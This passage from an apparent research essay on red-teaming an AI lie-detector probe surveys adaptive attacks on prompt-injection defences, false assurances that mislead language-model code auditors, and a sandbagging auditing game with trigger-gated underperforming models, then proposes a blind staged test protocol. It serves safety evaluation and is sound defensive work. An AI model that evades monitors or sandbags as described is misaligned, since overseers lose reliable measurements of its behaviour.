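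Most individual attempts failed. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% worked with MELON. The lower rate is still consistent with the claim that people beat MELON, because that takes only one success. Submissions succeeded more often with some defences than without them. On one model, the success rate was 9.3% without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. The difference probably reflects who attempted which challenge, and when, more than the effect of the filter.

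The entrants had zero knowledge by Carlini and Wagner's 2017 standard, but they could see the results of their attacks and adjust. Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker made a single set of images and never learned what happened to them. The entrants succeeded throughout with very limited information about the defences.

Nasr and colleagues nevertheless recommend that companies give human red teams the details of any defence. Their contest does not show how much those details would have helped the entrants. The success rate, measured by whether anyone succeeded, was already 100%, so it could hardly have shown an improvement. A comparison would need a finer measure, such as the number of attempts before the first success.

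### Static and adaptive tests in 2026

In 2026, He and colleagues tested seven of the same twelve defences on different models and found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On one small open model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model, the rate rose by 11.5 percentage points, making the average rise across the two models 15.8 points.

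The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose from cases where the model was vulnerable. Choosing easier cases would raise the adaptive success rate even if adapting achieved nothing. The gap between the two success rates therefore combines the effect of adapting with the effect of case selection, and separating them requires running both kinds of attack on the same cases.

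He and colleagues also report that their own defence kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, a much better result than for the other defences. But thirteen teams had similarly attacked their own defences before 2020, so an outside team's result would be more convincing.

Adaptive attacks can even succeed less often than static ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated test for prompt injection defences, sometimes had a lower success rate than a standard fixed attack, almost always against weak defences. Its attacks are subtler, and weak defences let blunt instructions through more often than subtle ones. Its designers also barred it from reusing existing attacks, so that they could measure what new ones added. A real attacker could use either kind, so *AutoDojo* treats the best result on each target, from old or new attacks, as the minimum a real attacker could achieve.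 Researchers recommended the same scoring rule for image classifiers.

In another test, persistence alone was enough to break every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds based on how the system responded, making more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each response for secrets before the user saw it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, one could be fairly confident that this attacker's success rate was below 0.02%. A different attacker, perhaps one who had read the code of the check, might do better.

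Some defences restrict what an agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that builders still test most of these on fixed attacks, which is why the earlier defences looked so strong, though a few builders have attacked their own designs. But the paper has no evidence that these defences would fail in the same way, and Nasr and colleagues left some of them out because their own attacks would fail in most of the scenarios. Generalising from twelve broken defences to all defences would be a mistake.

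#### Which details help

Most of these tests changed several things at once. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge. It describes a filter that checks requests to an AI agent against a list of permitted purposes. The developers had six language models attack the filter over multiple turns and gave them one of three levels of information: the general architecture, the exact model and the structure of its prompt, or the word-for-word list of what the filter allows.

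The list helped attackers most. Attackers who already knew there was a filter gained no further advantage from knowing the exact model. Even with the list, the strongest attacker failed more than 85% of the time. In all other conditions, the filter caught over 90% of attacks.

So some knowledge of the mechanism helps an attacker much more than the rest, and knowing which model underlies the detector may not help at all. This fits the result for the detector with the eleventh class, where knowing the exact parameters added only two points to what the attacker could achieve with a substitute. A red team short of time would benefit from first asking for whatever defines the line between allowed and flagged, which for the hypothetical probe would be the labelled answers and the threshold.

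However, the developers tested their own product, and an attacker can have the right information without using it well, as the first attack on the dropout detector showed. The small advantage from knowledge could mean that the filter is robust or that the six models used the list poorly.

There is less evidence about monitors of AI misbehaviour. Black-box testing has exposed brittle patterns in a probe that reads a model's internal states. *Out of Context Obfuscation*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, found that factual knowledge of a monitor did not by itself let language models evade it.

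### What the attackers had heard

Between them, these researchers varied how much attackers knew about the mechanism, how much feedback they got, and how hard and skilfully they tried. None of them gave two groups of attackers the same access and told only one group what the builder expected.

Attackers' expectations came into some of the studies by accident. Tramèr and colleagues write that they at first believed Asymmetrical Adversarial Training would resist their attacks, but they still cut its accuracy by almost two-thirds. However, they were unusually experienced and had set out to break thirteen defences, and nobody knows whether they would have found the flaw sooner if they had expected one.

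Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the methodology section of each defence's paper. This is close to disclosing the design while withholding the results, although a methodology section can also contain confident claims. They had no second attacker that read the whole paper, so we can't compare the two approaches. The contest entrants didn't know the defence existed, so they could not have absorbed its builder's confidence in it. But they also had no description of how it worked, so we can't tell from their success how either kind of ignorance affected their search.

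## Whether knowing the builder's expectations distorts the search

None of the attack studies varied expectations alone, but an early psychology experiment with rats did. The experimenters randomly assigned ordinary rats to students, but told some students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes and others that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The students who expected their rats to do well recorded better performance.

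Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, cite this experiment and ask whether expectations affect published biology too. They found 93 pairs of papers on evolution describing similar experiments. In one paper of each pair the researchers had worked blind, without knowing which animals or samples had received which treatment, and in the other they had not. The non-blind experiment reported the larger effect in 53 of the 83 pairs that had the necessary numbers.

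Holman and colleagues measured each effect as the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them, and counted it as positive if it went the way the experimenters had predicted. Their statistical model gave an average effect of 1.36 without blinding and 1.07 with it, so non-blind effects were about 27% larger. This estimate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.025 to 0.55, which would make non-blind effects anywhere from 2% to 68% larger.

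The comparison is also only a correlation. The non-blind experiments averaged 39 subjects and the blind ones 66, a difference that just missed statistical significance. If journals publish small experiments mostly when the effects are large, sample size could explain part of the 27%. Holman and colleagues also searched thousands of life-science papers by computer. Papers without blinding had a higher share of statistically significant results, but the exact p-values reported did not clearly differ.

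### Clinical trials point both ways

In some medical trials, a blinded and an unblinded assessor rated the same patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled such trials in three meta-analyses. According to Holman and colleagues, these showed that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 27%, 36% and 68%.

The MetaBLIND study, however, compared blinded and unblinded trials and found no clear average difference. Other comparisons have found one. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, which covers 224 oral health trials, reports larger effects when neither patients nor assessors were blinded. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) describe the overall evidence as inconsistent.

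These results can all be correct because the studies measured different things. When two people assess the same patients, the treatment is also the same, so a consistent gap between their ratings probably comes from what each assessor knew. Separate trials can also differ in their size, their patients and the care they provide, and any of these differences could hide a bias or be mistaken for one.

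The effect of unblinding also depends on the outcome being measured. An assessor who hopes that a drug works has some freedom in rating a patient's mood, but almost none in recording whether the patient has died. Suppose unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits by 36% when the outcome requires judgement and not at all when it doesn't. If a quarter of the trials in a comparison have outcomes that require judgement, the average exaggeration is only 9%, which would be easy to miss among the other differences between trials. Trials that use two assessors probably have outcomes that people could disagree about, so the effect should be largest in them.

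*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour, lists conditions that make an observation prone to bias: a poorly defined variable, a subject that is hard to perceive, a need for subjective assessment, or an observer with an interest in the result. Someone deciding whether a language model's answer was a lie may face all of these, so a builder's prediction is more likely to distort a red team's count of lies than its count of flags.

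But these studies tell us little about how people search. An attacker has to decide which weaknesses to look for, whereas a doctor rating a patient doesn't have to choose which patient to examine. Security experiments tell us more about how attackers decide where to look.

### Professional attackers and a warning about decoys

In the Tularosa study, professional red teamers spent a day attacking a simulated company network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of them. Everyone attacked the same 50 real computers. For about half of the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which looked like real computers when scanned but could not be broken into. Separately, about half read in their instructions that there might be deception on the network. The researchers assigned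 people to the four resulting groups at random.

| Decoys | Warning | People | Successful attacks reported, average | Alerts from one well-known exploit on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

With decoys on the network, people reported fewer successful attacks and sent less traffic to the real machines. When there were decoys to find, the warning also seems to have changed how people behaved. Those who had read it touched their first decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for the others. They aimed the main attack tool at twice as many decoys (3.4 against 1.7). They also made the fewest attempts to use the well-known exploit on real machines, though the evidence for that difference is borderline ($p = 0.05$).

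Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warning was so vague that it made participants less careful, and they rushed to find the deception. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." In an earlier pilot study, the instructions specifically mentioned decoys, and participants started more slowly.

Some of the results can also be read as evidence that the warning helped. Only 11 of the 30 people who had read it tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 who had not. The researchers see this as a sign that the warned group made less progress, but the warning may also have made people rightly suspicious of the decoys. But the only participant who correctly identified any decoys also mistook several real machines for decoys.

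A red team has to interpret its failures, so the attackers' own reports are relevant here. People who faced decoys without a warning were more likely than the control group to conclude that the network was secure, because they had no other explanation for why their attacks kept failing. The group with both decoys and a warning made the least progress, but only 24% of its members mainly described failures in their final reports, compared with 27% of the control group. The researchers suggest that the warning gave people an excuse for their failures.

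The study has weaknesses. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues compared the groups on many measures and left out the non-significant results to save space, so a few of the reported differences may be due to chance. The participants also had one day for work that would normally take more than half of them at least a week, and they faced no consequences for being noticed.

### Why a warning is only a partial analogue

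A warning about decoys is mostly mechanism knowledge, because it describes what the defender may have installed. It also encourages attackers to look for decoys, whereas a builder who says topic can't be a confound discourages them from checking it. The warning came from the organisers of the exercise, who weren't trying to defend a claim about a product.

The two groups without decoys provide a better test of expectations alone, because they attacked identical networks and differed only in that one group had read that there might be deception. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between them. The warned group reported fewer successes, 4.8 against 8.4, but with only 63 people and large differences between individuals, that could be chance.

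Some people in the warned group believed in decoys that did not exist. One of them wrote that the network was "filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on false leads. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the simulated network was too tidy for the warning to have much effect, since a real network is full of odd faults that an attacker could blame on deception. That is plausible, but they would need another experiment to show it.

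The study suggests that a vague expectation can redirect skilled attackers when there is something to support it. It doesn't show what they would do if they were falsely assured that part of the network was safe.

### False assurances in code audits

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested false promises of this kind on language models. Liu and Gao asked eleven model configurations from four vendors to decide whether short C or C++ functions contained a security flaw. The study used 916 pairs of functions, each with a known flaw in one version and the repair in the other, and covered 16,572 audits.

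Most of the audits came with notes from a program that analyses code. A note might describe an operation as protected, for instance because an earlier line checks that a number is not negative, or as lacking protection. Liu and Gao wrote the program themselves, so they knew which notes were true and could falsify them. A false assurance cited a line as containing the check that a flawed function lacked. A false alarm reported that a repaired function lacked a check it had. In both cases, the model had the code and could have found the error by reading it.

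Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations. On 83 flawed functions, the model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false ones. They then tested seven models they had not used before, and detection fell significantly for four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations. They raised it for deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 67% of repaired functions when the notes were true and 79% when they falsely reported a missing check. In its answers, the model usually responded to an alarm by examining the operation in question, finding the check and rejecting the note, which may explain the improvement. After an assurance, it often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. It disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

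Accuracy can be misleading here, because a model that calls nearly every function flawed has little room to be pushed further in that direction. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

$$A = \Delta_{\text{assurance}} - \Delta_{\text{alarm}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{assurance}}$ is the rise in the share of "safe" verdicts on flawed functions when false assurances replace true notes, and $\Delta_{\text{alarm}}$ is the rise in the share of "vulnerable" verdicts on repaired functions when false alarms replace true notes. $A$ is zero if a model follows both kinds of note equally. On average across the seven new models, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6 points. $A$ averaged 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

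One exception among the seven models was kimi-k2.6, which called most functions flawed regardless of the notes. Another, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms in the first set of functions and lost almost no accuracy there, but its detection rate fell by 11 points in a later set. In that later set, the rate for deepseek-chat fell by 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect seems to be real, but its size depends on the model and the code.

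### Could the models have caught the assurances?

Liu and Gao tested whether false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms. A model can refute an alarm by finding a check that exists, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that there isn't one. When asked to verify each note separately, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could catch most false assurances but did not verify them during a normal audit.

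Some of the difference in difficulty remained. In Liu and Gao's 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm for 48 of the repaired functions, but every false assurance for only 36 of the flawed ones. It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so a builder who passes on a correct suspicion can't be sure that the attacker will take it seriously.

Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. The most promising change reworded each assurance as a claim to verify, and raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82%. But Liu and Gao had picked it as the best of four approaches based on results from those same functions. On functions the model had not seen, the gain shrank to 7 points, from 38% to 45%, and was no longer significant. Printing the line of code that contradicted the false note did not help either.

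Detection was better when one request checked each note against the code and a second did the audit, using a list of the notes refuted in the first. On 300 unseen pairs, with hypotheses fixed in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for qwen-plus was 6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

Another result complicates the case for hiding assurances from a red team. When Liu and Gao deleted the assurances from the notes, deepseek-chat's detection did not improve on functions where the assurances had been false, and it fell by 10 points where they had been true. One possible reason is that the edited notes still listed the operations without raising any concern, which the model may have taken as a sign that all was well, but the study does not settle this. It shows that a false assurance is worse than a true note,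 but not that deleting the false assurance restores detection.

Letting the model audit the code before it saw any notes also did little to counter false assurances, although it made true notes more useful. The study is therefore only limited evidence that an attacker can protect itself by forming its own view first.

Of the experiments, Liu and Gao's is the closest to the builder's remark about topic. In both cases, someone looking for flaws reads that a specific flaw is absent but could find it by checking. However, Liu and Gao's auditors weren't attacking anything, and the assurances came from a tool rather than a builder with something to gain.

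### Better judgement or more suspicion

If assurances make auditors miss flaws, telling attackers that the detector probably has flaws might help them find more. But it might also lead them to report more flaws that don't exist.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (June 2026) examined this with eight language models in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They also asked the models whether functions were safe or vulnerable, but kept the code fixed and changed the surrounding information. Some prompts described the code's author as an expert or a beginner. Others gave the verdict of an earlier automated analysis, or described the task in more or less alarming terms.

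Changes to the description of the task had the most consistent effect. When the prompt asked models to check that the code followed security guidelines, they found about 3.5 points fewer flaws on average than with a neutral prompt. When it asked them to identify violations of the same guidelines, they found 16 points more. A red team hired to "confirm" that a probe is robust may likewise find fewer flaws than one hired to break it.

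However, the extra detections came with extra false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues plotted the change in the detection rate, $\Delta R$, against the change in the false-positive rate across 48 combinations of model and cue. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.994, so the two rates rose and fell almost exactly together:

$$\Delta \text{FPR} \approx 0.994\, \Delta R.$$

The cues had much the same effect as moving the threshold $t$ on the lie detector. Suppose an auditor flags 60 of 100 flawed functions and 50 of 100 sound ones. With a more alarming prompt, it flags 80 and 70. The auditor now finds a third more flaws but is no better at telling flawed functions from sound ones.

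Looking at individual answers confirmed this. Unusually, GPT-5.2 became more suspicious when the prompt said that a security expert had written the code. It changed its verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable" on nine flawed functions. It identified the actual flaw in only two and was partly right about two more. In the other five, it invented a different problem, so its verdict was correct by luck.

Liu and Gao's results look different because their notes were about specific operations, which a model can check, while a reputation or an earlier verdict doesn't give it anything in particular to check. False alarms moved verdicts less than false assurances did, because the models looked at the operation and often found that the alarm was wrong. If the false notes had only made the models more or less willing to call code vulnerable, both kinds would have moved verdicts equally.

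A builder who has doubts should describe them precisely. If the builder says "We think the probe may react to sarcasm," the attacker can test that. A vague warning such as "We aren't very confident in this probe" might only lead the attacker to accept weaker evidence for its own findings.

Extra suspicion does little harm if someone reruns every reported attack. But if the team counts suspicious results without rerunning them, it could give a good detector a bad score.

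### Agents asked to find flaws

Suspicion can also lead an attacker to dismiss good evidence. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tests whether AI agents can design their own experiments, using simulated laboratories built from the records of real ones. To check the simulation, Wan and Zhu ran Claude Opus 5.5 on four of the tasks and told it to focus on finding flaws in the simulation, such as readings that were physically implausible or contradicted the laboratory's files.

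The agents claimed 39 flaws. Wan and Zhu investigated every claim and classified them as follows.

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Real flaw | 13 |
| Acceptable limit of the simulation | 11 |
| False alarm | 15 |

A third of the claims were correct, and none of the 13 real flaws affected the scoring or an important decision. On one task, which used public data, every reading that the agent called physically implausible was a real measurement.

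On two of the four tasks, the agents made a more serious mistake. They found the most useful data in the task, which the designers had included so that an agent could tell the competing explanations apart, but recorded it as a flaw in the simulation.

An attacker testing the lie detector could do something similar. Suppose the probe gives high scores to answers in which the model contradicts what it said in a private note. An attacker convinced that the probe must depend on a confound might report "contradiction" as the confound, even though it is good evidence of lying. The builder might then retrain the probe to ignore contradictions and make the detector worse.

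This was a small test with one model and four tasks. Wan and Zhu do not say how many flaws the same model would have reported without being asked to, so the instruction may not have caused all 15 false alarms. The test still shows that asking for flaws produces claims that someone has to check.

### Assurances do the most harm

False assurances of safety have the strongest evidence of harm among the things a builder might tell an attacker. They caused several models to miss flaws those models could have found, and telling a model to be sceptical of the assurances did not reliably fix this. The missed flaws are also hard to notice afterwards, because an attacker who skips a test leaves no record of what the test would have found.

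Giving several attackers the same assurance makes it more likely that they all miss the same flaw. Suppose each of three attackers has a 75% chance of finding a topic confound, and the builder's assurance reduces this to 64%, the same drop as deepseek-chat's. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it rises from 1.6% to 4.7%. But they may not be independent, since an assurance that persuades one attacker to skip the topic could persuade the others too. The chance that all three miss it would then be higher still, and adding attackers would help less than the calculation suggests.

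Telling the red team about suspected weaknesses is less dangerous and may help, especially if the suspicions are specific. The evidence that it helps is thin, though. True notes about the relevant operations raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by only 6 points over no notes, and the gain was not statistically significant. Even a true hint can take time away from other targets, as with the Tularosa attackers who hunted for deception. If the builder says the probe reacts to sarcasm, the red team might spend its whole week on sarcasm and never test whether the probe reacts to topic.

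The security and code experiments did not test numerical predictions such as "you won't get it below 90%." The studies of blinding suggest that such a prediction would mainly affect how the team judges doubtful cases. It is reasonable to worry that it would also make the team stop searching too early, but there is no direct evidence for this.

None of these experiments gave attackers different expectations about the same AI monitor, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect. Red teams might resist assurances better than the code auditors did, since they are paid to prove the builder wrong. But assurances are harder for them to check. An auditor can refute a false note by reading a line of code, while an attacker who doubts that the topics are balanced may have to build a new set of lies and honest answers to find out.

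## How to disclose the detector and withhold the expectations

To follow both rules, a builder has to explain how the detector works without passing on their opinion of it. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can separate the two. Most of the material can be separated with some care and a third person's help. The builder's list of suspected weaknesses is the hardest item to separate.

### How expectations leak

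Suppose the builder of the lie detector sends the red team a copy of the project folder. It contains the weights, the constant and the threshold, which the attacker needs. It also contains a comment in the training code, "topics balanced, so no topic confound", a chart of the 95% result, and old experiments in which the builder tested answer length and found no problem. Anyone who reads the folder to learn how the probe works will also learn what the builder believes.

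Studies have reached different conclusions about how much code comments influence AI reviewers. In one that Liu and Gao cite, comments falsely claiming that code was safe misled language models that were looking for flaws. Hiding the comments from the models worked better than telling the models to distrust them. Another study they cite tested leading models on 100 samples and found no significant effect. Removing an opinion from a comment takes little effort, so a builder doesn't need to wait until the question is settled.

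Test data can reveal the builder's expectations even without comments. If the builder hands over tests for length, formatting and sarcasm but none for topic, an attacker may conclude that topic is not worth checking.

The wording of the brief matters too, at least for AI attackers. Shahriar and colleagues added one sentence to a neutral request to review code, saying that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays from false alarms. On C and C++ code, this lowered the share of flaws that the eight models found by an average of 25 percentage points. A sentence about the damage that a missed flaw could cause made almost no difference. A builder could easily write "false alarms slow our users down" in a brief. The attacker doesn't need this information, though it may be true and is relevant to choosing a threshold.

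Mentioning an earlier verdict can have a similar effect. Shahriar and colleagues told the models that an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. When the verdict was "safe", the rate of flaws detected was 28 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 41 points lower for Llama 3.3. Two of the eight models moved about 9 points the other way. Claude's rate still differed by 10 points with a milder cue, that the code had passed or failed its routine security checks. So a brief shouldn't mention that the probe has passed an internal review.

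### What someone can remove

Blinding needs at least two people. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a paper on blinding in experimental psychology, describes a data manager who hides the outcome and an analyst who designs the analysis. A detector test needs a custodian like the data manager, someone who sees everything but did not build the detector and will not attack it.

The custodian can delete charts, results and records of old experiments. Comments need more care, because many explain what the code does. The custodian could replace "topics balanced, so no topic confound" with "each topic supplies equal numbers of lies and honest answers", which keeps the fact and drops the inference. The custodian should then run the original and cleaned code on the same answers and confirm that the scores match, since a mistake during cleaning could change the detector.

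Some clues to the builder's expectations have to stay. The attacker needs the labelled training answers to look for confounds, and anyone who counts them will see that the builder balanced the topics. The attacker can also use the threshold and some control samples to work out that the builder aimed for a 1% false-positive rate. Neither clue comes with a claim that the probe is sound, so they probably do less harm than an assurance would.

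The custodian also can't withhold what the builder has already published. If the 95% figure is in a well-known paper, the attackers may have read it. The custodian can choose attackers who haven't, or at least ask the attackers what they have read and record their answers.

To check whether the cleaning worked, the custodian can give the package to a few people who will take no further part and ask them which weaknesses the builder has ruled out and what result it expects. If most of them guess correctly, the package still reveals the builder's expectations.

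### The list of suspected weaknesses

Suppose the builder suspects that the probe reacts to sarcasm, role-play and very short answers. The builder has worked with the probe for months, so these are good leads. But like the warning about decoys in the Tularosa study, they may draw the attacker away from everything else. The builder can handle the list in three ways.

| What happens to the list | Advantage | Drawback |
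|---|---|---|
| The builder shares it at once | Nobody spends time rediscovering known weaknesses | Nobody learns what the attacker would have found without it |
| The custodian seals it until the first search ends | The first search is independent, and the second can use the leads | The test takes longer, and the second search also benefits from practice |
| The custodian gives it to a second team | Two searches run at once, and the builder can compare them | A second team costs more, and the teams may differ in skill |

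Sharing the list immediately makes sense if the builder wants to fix as many flaws as possible quickly. Sealing it is better if the builder wants evidence that will persuade others and can afford only one team. A second team is worth paying for when a missed flaw would have serious consequences.

A sealed list can also show how thorough the first search was. Suppose the list has 10 weaknesses that later prove real. The first search finds 6 of them, plus 3 that the builder had not suspected. The team has found 60% of the weaknesses on the list. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 9 finds are 60% of the total, which is therefore

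$$\frac{9}{0.6} = 15.$$

The team and the builder know of 13 weaknesses between them, so about two remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because weaknesses that are easy for the builder to notice are likely to be easy for the team as well. The estimate is only possible if the team hasn't seen the list.

In the closest experiment to a sealed list, Liu and Gao showed a model the notes only after it had audited the code, but this did little to counter false assurances. A list can therefore still mislead an attacker that opens it late. Sealing the list still helps because the results of the first search are recorded before the attacker opens it.

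The attackers should check each entry once the list is open. When Liu and Gao used a separate request to verify the notes, removing the refuted ones raised detection under false assurances by 6 points, while keeping them and labelling them as contradicted by the code raised it by 13 points on the same functions. This suggests that the attackers should mark the builder's mistaken beliefs as mistaken instead of deleting them.

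### A staged test of the lie detector

To begin the test of the hypothetical probe, the builder writes down in a sealed document its predictions, the probe's suspected weaknesses and its reasons for confidence. The builder also sets a pass mark there. For example, the claim might fail if more than 10% of lies get past the probe. The mark is set in advance because a builder who sees the result first can usually find a reason to call it acceptable.

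The custodian needs a way to prove that nobody edited the document later. One way is to record a hash, a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. Liu and Gao recorded a hash for one of their predictions, but they published it only after collecting the data, and nobody outside the project confirmed that it was recorded earlier. The custodian should publish the hash, or give it to an outsider, before the attack starts.

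The builder also commits to publishing the result, whatever it is, as Oser says researchers do in a blind analysis.

Next, the custodian gives the red team the cleaned code, the weights, the threshold, the labelled answers and a working copy of the model. The brief could be as short as this:

> Find lies that the probe misses and honest answers that it flags. You may write any prompt, but you may not alter the model's internal states. Record every attempt, including failures.

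The team also gets the definition of a lie and a fixed amount of time. It doesn't get the pass mark, because it could infer from that how much success is enough.

Suppose the team has two weeks. It sorts the honest answers by subject and finds that the probe flags 12% of those about drug doses, compared with 1% overall. The builder had balanced the topics by counting "health" as one topic, but most of the health lies were about drugs and most of the honest health answers were about exercise. An attacker who had read that the probe couldn't be confounded by topic might never have checked for this. The team also gets 22 of 100 test lies past the probe. It then files its findings and logs with the custodian and can't change them afterwards.

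The custodian now opens the list, and the team searches for another week. The team confirms that the probe reacts to sarcasm and to very short answers, finds no problem with role-play, and raises the number of lies that get past the probe from 22 to 30. The report should give both figures. The builder can't attribute all 8 additional lies to the list, because the team also had another week and more experience with the probe.

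Finally, a judge decides whether each answer was a lie and whether the evidence supports each claimed confound. The custodian puts the findings from both searches and from the builder's list into the same format and shuffles them. The judge doesn't know who reported each finding or whether the probe flagged the answer. The custodian reveals the pass mark only after the judge has finished. With a mark of 10%, the claim had already failed in the first search.

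### The closest published protocol

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged blind test with several of these features. The aim was to find out whether investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, but the team gave two of them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

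A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging. They had the weights but did not know how the first team had trained the models. Anyone who accidentally learned something off-limits had to disclose it. A referee enforced the rules. Before the real game, the teams played a trial game with simpler models to test the handover and look for gaps in the barriers between them.

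The real game had two phases. The investigators had 160 person-hours in the first phase but could not train the models. In the second, they had 80 more person-hours and were able to train them. They received no results between the phases, so any improvement had to come from the new methods or the extra time, not from hints about the answers.

In the first phase, they classified only one of the five models correctly. They cleared one of the two sandbagging models and were suspicious of all three harmless ones. In the second phase, they got two right. Training on a single worked example revealed the sandbagger they had missed, and their confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But their confidence that the other sandbagger was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%.

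After the game, when everyone knew the answers, both teams worked together to try more methods. Some looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues write that this success is not strong evidence that the investigators could have won. Anyone reporting the second search in the probe test should be equally careful, because the attackers will have seen the builder's list by then.

The game is only a partial model for testing a detector. The investigators were not told how the models had been trained, which is mechanism knowledge, or which ones were sandbagging. The referee reviewed how the first team had made its harmless models, and so knew more than a blind judge should. Taylor and colleagues also had only one team of investigators and ten models, including those in the trial, so they could not estimate how reliable their detection methods were. No published protocol seems to disclose everything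 about a detector, seal the builder's expectations and use a blind judge.

### Why the blind search comes first

Once a team has seen the builder's list, its searches can't show what it would have found alone, so the custodian withholds the list until the team has submitted its first report. This order also helps with attribution, because everything in the first report came from the team's own search, while a finding in the second may have come from the list.

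This doesn't apply in the same way to knowledge of how the detector works. Builders who want to know how the probe would do against an attacker without its weights can run that test before handing the weights over, or use a separate team. If time is short, this is the test to skip.

A fresh team is better than a second search by the same team when the builder wants to measure how much the list helps, because a fresh team has had no practice on this probe. A fresh team is also better when the first team has become attached to a theory. In the sandbagging game, the investigators began the second phase at least 90% sure that all three harmless models were sandbagging, and ended it 92% and 95% sure about two of them. They ran out of time to use their new method on one of these two, so attachment may not be the reason, but a new team would not have started with those beliefs.

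Keeping the same team is cheaper, and its members already understand the detector. If the main aim is to find flaws, that knowledge may be more useful than a clean comparison.

### No evasions in 60 attempts

Suppose the builder skips all this and hires people who know nothing about the probe. They make 60 attempts to get a lie past it, and all 60 fail. If the true success rate of such attempts is $p$, the chance of 60 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

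$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

So the builder can say with 95% confidence that attempts of this kind by uninformed attackers succeed less than 4.9% of the time. That is useful to know, but the bound doesn't apply to attackers who have the weights, because none of the 60 attempts came from one. Thousands more attempts by uninformed people would lower the bound only for that group.

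The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 60 attempts were ten minor variations on each of six ideas, and variations of the same idea always succeed or fail together, there were only six independent trials. The upper bound is then $1 - 0.05^{1/6}$, or about 39%. A report that gives the number of attempts should therefore also describe how different they were.

### Testing again after every repair

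After the first round, the builder of the lie detector adds honest answers about drugs to the training data and retrains the probe. The builder then reruns the red team's 22 successful attacks, and only 2 get through. The red team designed those attacks for the old probe, so they are static against the new one, and the result doesn't show that the success rate has fallen from 22% to 2%.

Athalye and colleagues write that if someone modifies a defence after an evaluation, an adaptive attack has to account for the new version. They compare the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data, which developers hold back to measure the finished model. If developers adjust the model to improve its score on that data, the score no longer fairly measures how the model will do on other data. Similarly, once a builder has used an attack to repair a detector, that attack's failure against the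 repaired detector is weak evidence that other attacks will fail.

Each repair therefore needs a new attack by someone who knows about the repaired detector. The custodian should tell the attackers what has changed, such as the added answers about drugs, because that is mechanism knowledge, but should leave out expectations such as "This fixes the topic problem." A fresh team has an advantage because the old one may return to the weakness it found before, but the old team will notice sooner if the repair has only moved the problem. A builder with enough money could use both.

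Repeated testing has a trap of its own. Suppose that none of the repairs work and that each new team has a 70% chance of finding the flaw. A builder who hires up to four teams and stops as soon as one finds nothing has a

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$$

chance of getting a clean result. The last test looks like success, but the builder has only waited for a team to fail. A report has to include every round, not just the last one. The last round also has to cover the version that the builder actually deploys.

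### Measuring both effects with planted confounds

Researchers could plant confounds to measure how much expectations and knowledge of the mechanism each affect attackers of the same monitor. A custodian could train 20 versions of the probe, each with one known confound added to its training data, and count how many confounds a team identifies. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying new attacks on deliberately broken models.

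The experiment needs at least four teams, each with a different combination of information. Suppose they find the following numbers of confounds.

| | Not told the builder's expectations | Told the builder's expectations |
|---|---|---|
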